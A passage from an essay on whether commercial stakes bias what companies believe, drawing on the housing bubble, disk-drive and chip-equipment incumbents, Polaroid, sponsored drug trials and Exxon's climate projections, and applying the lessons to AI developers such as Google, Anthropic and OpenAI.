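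Competition between developers creates a bigger difficulty. In the basic model, firms help each other when the technology is sound, whereas one AI developer's success often takes customers from another. Bénabou's more general version allows for this, because in it, the spread of denial depends on how other people's mistakes affect you after bad news. But in both versions, anyone who accepts the bad news stops. An AI developer might accept it and still continue because it fears a less careful rival would get ahead, so two companies that keep racing after a warning aren't necessarily in denial.

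The model probably describes people within one company better than it describes rival companies. Colleagues gain or lose together through their shares, reputations and specialised skills. A good AI researcher can leave for a competitor within weeks, which should weaken the effect, but a crash that ruined one developer's shares would probably hurt the competitor's too. Bénabou noted when he published the model that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or a market. His evidence on organisations came largely from case studies and official inquiries, including the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

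### Mortgage managers and their own houses

The housing bubble before 2008 is better evidence of what people in a booming industry sincerely believed. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether the people who packaged and traded mortgages knew a crash was coming. If they did, they should have protected their own money. The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006 and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law.

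The managers showed no sign of foreseeing the crash. In 2005, 2.4 per 100 homeowners among them sold a home without replacing it, compared with 4.4 of the analysts and 6.0 of the lawyers. The rate of buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one was 12.1 per 100 for the managers, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustments for age and for owning several homes, the difference in purchases was clear against the analysts but could have been chance against the lawyers. The managers were especially eager to buy, relative to the analysts, in Southern California, where the boom and bust were larger than in New York, though few people in the sample lived there.

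Cheng and colleagues also estimated that the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010. Of that gap, 2.7 points came from buying and selling homes during the period, rather than from the homes they owned at the start. Within the mortgage business, people who sold the securities lost more by trading homes than people who bought the securities. This is hard to reconcile with the popular view that sellers knew they were selling their customers bad securities.

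The managers' fast-rising pay might explain their purchases even if they weren't optimistic about house prices. Their average income at the time of purchase, taken from mortgage applications, rose 37% from the early 2000s to the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, although the income data were noisy. The managers had also bought noticeably more than both comparison groups in 2002, before the period the researchers treat as the bubble, so some of the difference may reflect a lasting taste for property.

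The study is strong evidence against the idea that these managers privately expected a general housing crash. It doesn't cover top executives or isolate beliefs about the riskiest mortgages, which the managers did not take out themselves. The researchers also couldn't see whether any manager had bet against housing in some other way, and they acknowledge that a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

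It is unclear whether the managers' jobs made them optimistic or whether people who were already confident in house prices went into mortgages. Bénabou cites related work on banks that kept many of these securities and lost heavily. Their analysts understood fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell, but they gave a fall a very low probability. Similarly, engineers at an AI developer could describe a loss of control in detail and still consider it remote.

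Personal investments are a weaker test of beliefs about AI catastrophe than of beliefs about housing prices. A manager who foresaw the housing crash could have saved money by selling a house. An AI researcher who expects a global catastrophe gains little by selling shares, since the money might be useless afterwards. Personal investments should reveal more about whether researchers really believe that scaling will continue to pay.

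### The argument over employees' shares

AI company staff and their critics have argued about this in public, mostly over Anthropic. The critics want people who judge a model's safety to hold no shares in the company that sells it, because an evaluator with shares may lose a fortune by reporting that further training is unsafe. They add that nobody can yet measure the danger well, so it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision matters, and honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear. Kunda makes a similar point about justifications.

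Some employees accept that owning shares creates a conflict of interest and keep them anyway. One who works on Claude's character cited reasons including future donations, family, financial security and the freedom to choose later work. They planned to keep their personal spending low enough to be able to leave, and to reconsider holding the shares if their role changed. A cash salary also creates a conflict, since an employee who makes trouble can lose the job.

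Another employee doubted that the shares mattered much. When arguing inside Anthropic for something commercially costly, this person never noticed thinking about the shares' value. Friends, colleagues, status and the fear of saying something wrong seemed to be much stronger influences. Critics replied that people often fail to notice what sways them. The lawsuit experiments support the critics, since students who knew about the bias still thought they were free of it. But the experiments also support the employee, because a side in a dispute and a few course points were enough to produce a large bias. An evaluator who gave up every share could therefore still be biased by being on one side.

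Employees' pledges to charity can increase the sum that depends on the share price. By one employee's account, early staff could pledge up to half their shares and Anthropic would contribute three times as much. Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and pledges half. If the company's contribution is also in shares, $20 million goes to charity and $5 million stays with the employee. If the share price then halves, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. The pledge halved the employee's personal stake but raised the total that depends on the share price from $10 million to $25 million. For someone who cares a great deal about those charities, the pressure may have grown.

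The employee who doubted the influence of shares went further, arguing that colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes, so an employee who gave up their own shares would lose perhaps 1% of their altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a fair reply to the demand that one evaluator give up shares, but it strengthens the worry about the company as a whole, because it implies that even an employee with no shares would have reason to protect the share price.

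There is also a case for holding shares, because a warning from someone who would lose money by it may persuade colleagues who also hold shares. Outsiders are less likely to be persuaded, since some already believe that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

Some critics think the debate about individuals overlooks the larger problem of how companies make decisions. If a company cares only about money and must choose between a release that might destroy the world and a delay that might bankrupt it, it will choose whichever is less likely to ruin it, because the two disasters are equally bad for it financially. Even if all its employees prefer the delay, the release can still go ahead without any executive planning it that way, because worried people never applied, objectors leave one at a time, or each team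 sees only part of the danger.

In Bénabou's model, the same people can settle into either realism or denial. This supports a version of the argument, but it doesn't establish that AI companies have settled into denial. An OpenAI researcher gave a more ordinary explanation for that company, saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that most of those who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The researcher said most other employees treat the work as a job and have no strong views on where it leads. If so, the company's apparent confidence would be partly a selection effect and partly indifference, with less self-deception than critics assume.

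The same researcher argued that staff can disagree with their employer for years without talking themselves into its view. The researcher also argued that they can get a lot of safety work done, because the teams that build new models mind losing 5% of their computing power much less than a delay. A critic replied that safety work that never delays a release is what one would expect from a company that tolerates safety only while it requires little sacrifice.

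That critic's broader theory was that AI companies drop safety commitments whenever these threaten their power, and that employees then find reasons to approve. During Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military use, the critic used this theory to make a testable prediction that the company would either give in, at once or gradually, or be destroyed. The critic also promised to think better of Anthropic if it lost the government's business and remained a leading developer. Anthropic refused to give in and is still among the leaders, despite President Trump's order that federal agencies drop it. One case can't settle how Anthropic would act in others, but by the critic's own standard this one counts in its favour.

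Employees at several companies also say they stay because a less responsible rival would take over if their own company failed. This may be true for some of them, but it can't be true of every company at once, and it is a convenient belief for anyone who owns shares in their employer. A fair test would be to ask staff at each developer, in confidence, to rank all the developers by how responsibly they would use a lead. If most people put their own employer first, many of them must be wrong, and selection or motivated belief would be likely explanations.

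## What past incumbents got right and wrong

Nobody can yet check most of what AI developers believe about rival methods or about danger, because the outcomes lie in the future. Older industries have had time to produce outcomes, which historians and economists have used to check how accurately established firms judged the technologies that threatened them and the harm their own products could do.

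### Christensen's disk drives

The best-known theory of why incumbents fail comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor who studied makers of hard disk drives. Their customers had always valued drives that held more data. When a new technology increased capacity, established firms tended to bring it to market first and keep their position. But new firms led the move to smaller drives, which were light and rugged though they held less at first, while the established firms struggled or failed.

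*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory that grew from this pattern. Products often improve faster than customers' needs grow, so established firms end up selling more performance than many buyers can use. A newcomer then offers a product that is worse by the usual measure but smaller, cheaper or more convenient. It appeals to customers at the fringe of the market and eventually improves enough to satisfy the mainstream too. Christensen called such a product a disruptive innovation, as opposed to a sustaining innovation, which is an improvement that existing customers already want.

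In Christensen's theory, incumbents needn't believe anything false about the technology. He meant the theory as an alternative to explanations that blamed inertia or faulty thinking by managers. A manager can correctly forecast next year's sales of small disk drives, see that the margins are low and the best customers don't want them, and decide not to make them. If the manager misjudges anything, it is how good small drives will be in ten years.

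Later research complicated the theory by showing that the same innovation can threaten one firm and help another. The internet suited the way catalogue retailers already made money, but not the way shops did. Research on newspapers found that managers who saw digital media as a threat spent more on it than managers who saw it as an opportunity. But spending alone didn't save their newspapers. One newspaper that did keep its lead had run its digital business as a separate venture from the start.

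### A machine dismissed as a copy

The history of chip-making equipment shows how a company can spend heavily on a new technology and still misjudge it. One such machine, the photolithographic aligner, shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) traces the history of the aligner industry from 1962 to 1986, using sales and research spending for every product and interviews with more than a hundred people.

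The basic parts of an aligner hardly changed in that time. Every machine had a light source, a lens or similar device, a system for lining up the mask, and a mechanism to hold everything in place. But four times a new design changed how the parts had to work together, and each time the industry's leader failed to make the transition. The table shows each type of machine's share of total sales over the whole period.

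| Type of aligner | Leading firm | A firm established in the previous type |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

In nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the new type. Henderson and Clark's explanation is that a company organises itself around the design it already sells. Engineers meet every week if their parts affect each other but rarely talk otherwise, and everyone learns which information to ignore. These habits save a lot of time, but when a new design makes different interactions between parts important, they cause engineers to miss the information the company most needs.

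Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask a small distance away. Kasper introduced a machine that could do both, but treated it as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. That mechanism only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up in a contact aligner, but in a proximity aligner it has to hold them exactly parallel, at a precise distance, while the light is on.

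When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed errors elsewhere in their manufacturing process, because it believed such errors had caused most of the trouble with its older machines. Canon then launched a proximity aligner that worked well. A Kasper team examined it and called it "merely a copy" of Kasper's own. The team's checklist was based on contact aligners and gave no credit for the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

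GCA later called Nikon's machine a copy as well. Perkin-Elmer's engineers made a subtler mistake about steppers, which expose the wafer one small area at a time. They correctly forecast how each component would improve but failed to see how much better the improved components would work together.

These companies held false beliefs that favoured their own products. But an engineer with no shares in Kasper, trained on the same contact aligners and using the same checklist, could also have concluded that Canon's machine was a copy. Kasper's mistake fits an organisational filter better than motivated belief, although the two are hard to tell apart years later. Henderson and Clark's interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, after the outcome was known. Kasper also had other troubles, including rapid changes of top management and difficulty with high-volume manufacturing.

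Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used data from the same industry to separate firms' willingness to invest in innovation from their ability to innovate well. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, as economic theory predicts. When they tried to exploit radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'.

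This difference in productivity can mislead an honest company. Customers rarely used Kasper's machine in proximity mode, so Kasper's own sales suggested that proximity aligners were not much good. A company that tries a rival method with the wrong skills gets poor results and will naturally take them as evidence against the method, even though they partly reflect its own skills.

### Delay without a false belief

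Disk drive manufacturers had less to misunderstand, because they largely agreed on which formats were coming and each had to decide when to start making them. Even so, only about half of the established firms ever moved to a new generation of drives, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers, according to a 2013 draft of Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*.

Igami wanted to know how much of this delay came from the replacement effect, or firms' reluctance to displace their own sales. In the model, each manufacturer decides every year whether to stay in business, leave, or launch the new drive, while anticipating what the others will do. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, and so how much of its existing sales a firm would lose by launching. Igami then estimated the costs of innovating that best explained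 what the firms did. Finally, Igami simulated the same history with established firms ignoring the loss of their old sales.

The published paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers to the replacement effect. Established firms lagged even though they had strong reasons to move first and substantially lower costs of innovating. This suggests that most of their reluctance can be explained without assuming they held mistaken beliefs. In the draft, Igami suggested that much of what researchers had called organisational inertia may be the replacement effect.

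The remaining 43% doesn't measure bias, because the model assumes that firms forecast the industry correctly on average and so can't detect misjudgment directly. A firm that held back because it wrongly expected small drives to fail would appear in the model as a firm with high costs. Igami estimated lower costs for established firms than for newcomers, so either the established firms were not very pessimistic about the new drives or their true cost advantage was even larger than estimated.

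### Polaroid's laboratory and its managers

Polaroid is the case where a commercial stake most plausibly shaped what senior people believed. The company sold instant cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid to study how managers' beliefs affect a company's ability to adapt. Davies's *Technology & Strategy*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reproduces a remark from the study that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning film. The belief had served Polaroid well, with sales growing by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s.

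Gavetti retold Polaroid's story in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business. Polaroid began research on digital imaging in the early 1980s. Its digital group first tried to build an electronic instant camera, but the technology wasn't ready. By 1993 the group had a working megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first, and wanted to sell it. Senior managers refused because the camera used no film. They moved the group to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

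The managers knew about the camera. They may have been protecting income they correctly thought it would hurt, or they may have been unable to imagine photography without film. Gavetti favours the second explanation and calls it cognitive inertia. The two are hard to separate because the managers' income and their habits of thought both favoured film. The digital group also had a stake, since its members' careers depended on digital photography.

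It is also unclear how wrong Polaroid's managers were. They doubted that there was much money in camera hardware, and they were fairly right. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that Fujifilm, which many people credit with handling the digital transition properly, survived by moving into coatings, cosmetics and document processing, and barely recovers its operating costs on cameras. The Polaroid managers' mistake was to assume that people would keep buying film. Selling the 1993 camera might have shown them this without saving the company.

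Kodak's managers did not dismiss digital photography, although people often tell that story about Kodak too. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined internal organisation charts, technical reports and speeches, along with public filings, for the half-century before Kodak's bankruptcy. The study found limited evidence of inertia and a great deal of evidence that Kodak had tried to change. The company spent heavily on research for decades, sold several digital products, bought firms with promising imaging technology and, from the 1980s, gave digital work its own business units.

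### How common the failures are

King and Baatartogtokh checked Christensen's theory against his own examples. They took 77 cases from the two books in which he and Michael Raynor developed it, and questioned at least one expert on each. They didn't mention disruption until the end of each conversation, so that the experts wouldn't shape their answers to fit the theory. The table shows how often the experts doubted each of four elements of the theory.

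| Element of the theory | Doubtful cases, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 |
| The products were outrunning what customers needed | 60 |
| The firms had the ability to respond to the newcomer | 30 |
| The firms floundered as a result | 29 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. That standard is strict, since a case can miss one element and still involve a serious misjudgment. But Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases should fit it better than a random selection would.

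The 30 cases in which firms could not have responded matter most for the question of bias, because managers' beliefs made little difference in them. Postal services had very little control over their prices and labour practices, so they could not fight off email. Regulation kept US airlines from competing on price until 1978. The experts did find misjudgment in other cases. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. Like Kasper, they took their own poor results as evidence about someone else's product. One expert, who directs a research programme on corporate strategy, thought that such errors were exceptions and that managers make the right choice on average.

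Critics of incumbents can also be wrong, as some of Christensen's forecasts were. He and the management scholar Joseph Bower warned that firms sticking with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making the very error they had described. By the time King and Baatartogtokh wrote, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch ones. Marks was right even though he had a commercial interest in his answer, and his critics, who had no drives to sell, still had a theory to defend. Christensen and Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray imaging improved so much that ultrasound remained a specialised tool.

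Newcomers can also win simply because there are more of them. In at least 30% of the 77 cases, a new opportunity such as the motorway or the internet attracted many firms trying different business models. If five established firms and 95 newcomers each try one idea, and every idea is equally likely to be the best, a newcomer will win 95% of the time, even if the established firms judged the opportunity as well as anyone.

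### Starting from the technologies

In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) started with products rather than failed companies. A sample of failed companies would overrepresent bad judgment. They took categories of household durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994 and searched the history of each for important innovations since 1850. Three experts rated each innovation on how much its technology differed from earlier technology and how much more it offered users. Of the 64 innovations with reliable data, 53 counted as radical.

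Incumbents, the firms that had sold the previous generation of product, introduced 47% of the radical innovations, and newcomers introduced 53%. The difference was small enough to be chance. Incumbents' share rose from 27% before the Second World War to 74% after it. Even 27% is disproportionately high, because incumbents are a tiny fraction of the firms that could enter a market.

Chandy and Tellis tentatively suggest that large companies became more inventive after World War II by splitting into independent divisions. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko had two divisions compete to develop new watches, and in 1969 it became the first company to sell a quartz watch. A leading Swiss maker of mechanical watches adopted quartz only after its position had weakened. Both companies had a large mechanical watch business to protect, so the size of that business can't explain why Hattori-Seiko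 adopted quartz earlier.

This count is good evidence that incumbents often back radical technology, but weak evidence about how well they judge it. The list includes only categories that succeeded, so it can't show how many promising ideas incumbents turned down or how many bad ones they backed. The count also treats incumbents as a group. If one of an industry's ten established firms introduces the new product, the innovation counts as an incumbent's even if the other nine dismissed it.

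Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, partly solved the first problem by including failures. They followed all 36 technologies ever sold in seven markets, from electric lighting to painkillers. They recorded whether each one overtook the leading technology on the main measure of performance, such as monitor resolution. They also recorded whether a firm using it overtook the largest firm using the market's most popular technology.

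Of the 36 technologies, 22%, or about eight, overtook the leader's performance and unseated the leading firm. Another 33% overtook the leader's performance without unseating the firm, and 45% did neither. In Christensen's classic story, a newcomer with an inferior product unseats the market leader. Such attacks accounted for a quarter of the cases in which a leading firm lost its place, which would be about two. Technologies from firms already in the market unseated the leader 29% of the time, compared with 16% for technologies from newcomers.

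Sood and Tellis counted a firm as an incumbent if it sold anything in the market, however small its share, so some of those upsets were minor players overtaking a slow leader, roughly as Christensen would expect. There were only about eight upsets in all, so one or two different outcomes would change the percentages considerably.

Most of the technologies in these histories improved in bursts, with long periods of no progress in between, so even a careful firm would struggle to judge a rival. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost 20 years, fell behind a competing technology, and then improved enough to regain the lead. A lighting company that dismissed it in the fifteenth year of stagnation would have had good evidence for doing so.

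The failure rate among all rival technologies must be higher than 45%, because ideas abandoned in the laboratory were never counted. This makes incumbents' famous misjudgments a poor guide to bias. Suppose established firms turn down 200 technologies, giving each a 5% chance of success, and ten succeed. The firms' forecasts were right on average, but a historian who writes only about the ten successes will find that incumbents dismissed every one. If the firms had given each technology a 0.5% chance, they would have been badly biased, but the historian would find the same ten cases. To tell the difference, the historian would also need to know about the other 190 technologies and the probabilities the firms had in mind.

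Nobody in this literature has worked out those probabilities. The research shows that incumbents sometimes misjudge rivals in their own favour, but it does not support a general rule that they fail to foresee change. The most detailed cases involve bad filters at least as much as wishful thinking, and much of the delay that looks like blindness has a financial explanation.

### Drug companies testing their own drugs

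A firm that misjudges a rival technology eventually loses sales, but when it misjudges the harm its own product does, much of that harm falls on other people, so competition does less to correct the mistake.

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how companies assess their own products. Most published trials declare who paid for them, so researchers can compare manufacturer-funded trials with others. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, which adds that earlier reviews reached the same or similar results.

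Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

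Sloppy methods don't seem to be the cause. Sponsored trials did as well as others on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported all the outcomes they measured. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality checks don't detect.

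Bias could enter when a manufacturer decides which drug to test, at what dose, against which alternative and for how long. Each decision can favour the product even if the trial is otherwise impeccable. Some of the difference in results may have another cause, because a company that pays only for trials of its most promising drugs will get better results without any bias.

One comparison avoids these difficulties because it measures how often trials' conclusions agreed with their own results. Sponsored trials had 0.83 times the agreement rate of other trials, so if the conclusions matched the results in 90 of 100 independent trials, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. This is the review's best evidence that the stake affects interpretation, because a promising drug can explain good results but not conclusions that go beyond them. However, the estimate comes from only six papers,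 and its confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.98, almost includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The evidence is weakest on harms. Only four papers compared harms in sponsored and independent trials, and their combined result was too imprecise to tell whether sponsored trials report harms less often, more often or equally often. The review shows that companies' assessments of whether their products work lean in their favour. It is reasonable to suspect the same of their safety assessments, but the review doesn't establish it.

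### What Exxon's scientists knew

The oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, assessed one danger of its products, global warming, very well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found 16 projections of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003, in a search of 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they had built or run themselves, usually with outside collaborators, and reported the other four from other researchers' work.

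They then compared each projection with the observed warming and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for how much carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate had actually changed. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007.

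A vague forecast can pass this kind of test because its margin of error is wide, so Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much closer it came than a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection would score 100%. Exxon's projections averaged 67% to 75%, similar to the independent models, and had margins of error no wider than those models did. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000.

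Supran and Oreskes reported in 2017 that most of the public communications they examined from Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt about climate change, whereas in its internal documents Exxon overwhelmingly accepted that it was real and caused by people. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran said the company had publicly exaggerated uncertainty and pretended not to know whether anyone would be able to measure the warming.

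Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have a stake in this dispute because they gave expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil shares. That is a reason to check how they characterised the public statements, because doing so takes judgment. It matters less for the projections, since anyone can repeat the comparison using the public documents and temperature records. The researchers also chose Exxon partly because it had been so active in challenging climate science, so its record can't show how common this behaviour is among companies.

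In sponsored drug trials, the assessment itself is biased toward the product, so a reader who had every published result would still get too favourable a picture. Exxon's own assessment was about as good as anyone's, and only its public account was biased. Disclosure would have fixed most of the problem at Exxon, but it does much less for drug trials, where the sponsor is usually already disclosed.

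Exxon's scientists may have stayed accurate partly because the physics left limited room for wishful thinking, and because they worked with academics and published in journals where other experts could find mistakes. It may also have helped that no product launch depended on whether a projection came out at 0.15 or 0.25 degrees, whereas a drug trial often decides whether a product earns anything.

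It is harder to tell what Exxon's executives believed. A 1982 briefing with a temperature projection circulated widely among managers, so the information reached them. They may have accepted it and misled the public, or they may have persuaded themselves that the uncertainties were larger than their scientists thought. In the second case, their public statements were sincere, but their own judgment was biased. The research department's accurate forecasts are compatible with either explanation.

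### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kasper's kind of mistake seems most likely in AI when a rival method rearranges familiar parts. A neural network that connects the usual components in a new way may look to a developer like something it has already tried. If the developer then scores it on tests designed for its own models, it is judging the rival method as Kasper did. A symbolic system is too different for anyone to call it a copy, so the greater risk is that a developer asks people who have spent their careers on neural networks to try it, gets poor results, and blames the method.

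Such mistakes should be easier to correct in AI, because researchers read each other's papers and often change employers. But Canon could prove Kasper wrong by selling a better machine. A newcomer whose method works only with tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power can't easily prove a leading AI developer wrong this way. A newcomer can afford to demonstrate methods that need far less computing power, and those methods threaten the developers' investments most.

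The replacement effect probably matters less among AI developers than it did among drive makers, at least for ordinary new models, because developers already replace their own models every few months. Large companies with another business to protect are closer to Polaroid's position. The obvious candidate is Google, which had its own chatbots before ChatGPT appeared.

The results of drug trials lean toward the sponsor, even though trials have agreed procedures and outcomes that anyone can count, and independent researchers often test the same product. This is a warning for AI safety tests, which have far less of this structure. Developers make the same sort of choices as drug companies when they decide which dangers to test for and how hard to try to provoke bad behaviour. Checking that a developer carried out its tests properly would not catch a bias in those choices. The size of the effect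 in medicine can't be applied to AI, though, because it may partly reflect which drugs companies choose to test.

Exxon's pattern fits the leading AI developers less well. Several of them warn publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, which Exxon did not do about oil. If their private and public views differ, the difference is more likely to be about how soon the danger will come, or how safe a particular model is, than about whether the danger exists. Such a difference would also be harder to find. Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's projections with four decades of temperature records, but there is no comparable record for checking estimates of the chance that people lose control of an AI system. A historian with every internal document could learn whether a developer's staff believed what the company said, but not whether they were right.

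## How AI developers have judged rival paradigms

Enough time has passed to check some of AI developers' judgments about competing methods. Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT but chose not to release it. The leading developers bet on scaling even though several famous researchers told them it would fail. In early 2025 a Chinese company released a model that cost far less to use than theirs.

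### Google's unreleased chatbot

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all of today's leading models. By January 2020, the company had a chatbot called Meena. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) reported that Meena scored 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86% for people. They wrote that Google would not offer a public demonstration yet because of the challenges of safety and bias.

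Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote an internal memo about Google's chatbot Meena titled "MEENA Eats The World". He predicted that language models would enter many parts of life and take up most of the world's computing power. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that key decision makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters as Meena.

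Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas kept pushing to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant, and put a demonstration online. Executives repeatedly refused, at least once saying that the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. People familiar with the company said that years of public controversy over its AI had also made executives wary of the risk to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue.

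The technical doubts were real. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), which describes Meena's successor, set out safety objectives for the model's replies and reported progress on them, but did not suggest that the problem was solved. OpenAI had no search business to protect, yet it also held back GPT-2 at first for fear of misuse. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, it soon had to limit the length of conversations because some had become disturbing.

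But people at Google mixed the technical doubts with the commercial ones. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked there at the time, recalled that about half of those who had tried LaMDA were "brutal skeptics". In his account, quoted in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, they objected that it would never be safe, would always invent answers and would undermine the search business. The other half, including Suleyman, thought it was the future of search. He left to start a chatbot company and now runs Microsoft's AI division, so he has reasons to remember the sceptics as short-sighted.

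Google's executives were fairly open about their worry over reputation. A week or so after ChatGPT's release, an employee asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur reported. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared a chatbot's mistakes would make users trust Google's other products less. This is the replacement effect applied to trust as well as revenue, since the same false answer could harm Google much more than it harmed OpenAI.

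The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed Google's commercial stake, which makes it possible to apply one of the tests described earlier. Before then, Google lost little by waiting. Afterwards, it could lose users with each month of delay. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot that used some of the same technology, although tools built on LaMDA still sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It reversed its decision even though its opinion of the technology's flaws seems to have changed very little. A change in incentives fits that pattern better than a false belief about safety. It also means that the safety standard Google had cited was partly commercial.

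Some employees still held the old objection after the company had dropped it. At a meeting in March 2023, one pointed out that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models", according to Fortune (2023).

Different payoffs explain why Google refused to release its chatbot, but not why it was slow to build bigger ones, since training a larger model internally would have risked neither its reputation nor its search revenue. Google's co-founder Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, told a Stanford audience that after publishing the transformer the company "didn't take it all that seriously" and underinvested in computing power for it. He called fear of releasing something that says "dumb things" a separate mistake. Pichai is less self-critical in Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), where he rejects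 the idea that Google missed the early wave and says it held its chatbot back over quality and safety.

Brin's account deserves more weight on the question of investment, because he was admitting his own company's mistake. But Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3, in April 2022, so the neglect had ended before ChatGPT appeared. Outsiders can't tell whether the neglect was an honest error or a motivated one. In 2018 most experts outside Google didn't expect much from larger language models either.

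The evidence doesn't favour an organisational filter. Pichai saw a demonstration of LaMDA in 2021 and personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay, but did not promise to release their chatbot. Both left that year to found Character.AI. Ilya Sutskever had already gone from Google to OpenAI, and Suleyman left too. Each departure removed a believer, which probably left the remaining staff more sceptical on average. Shazeer returned to help lead Gemini after a later deal with Character.AI, worth $2.7 billion according to ServeTheHome.

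Google may also have overestimated how easily it could catch up. Blake Lemoine, an engineer it had fired for publicly claiming that LaMDA was sentient, said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, Google would release LaMDA and easily beat it. Google later released Bard, which did not beat ChatGPT. If executives shared Lemoine's confidence, they would have underestimated the risk of waiting.

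In this case the incumbent's commercial interest favoured caution. Until a competitor moved first, Google had a financial reason to agree with anyone who wanted chatbots tested for longer, because waiting protected its advertising revenue.

### Why developers bet on scaling

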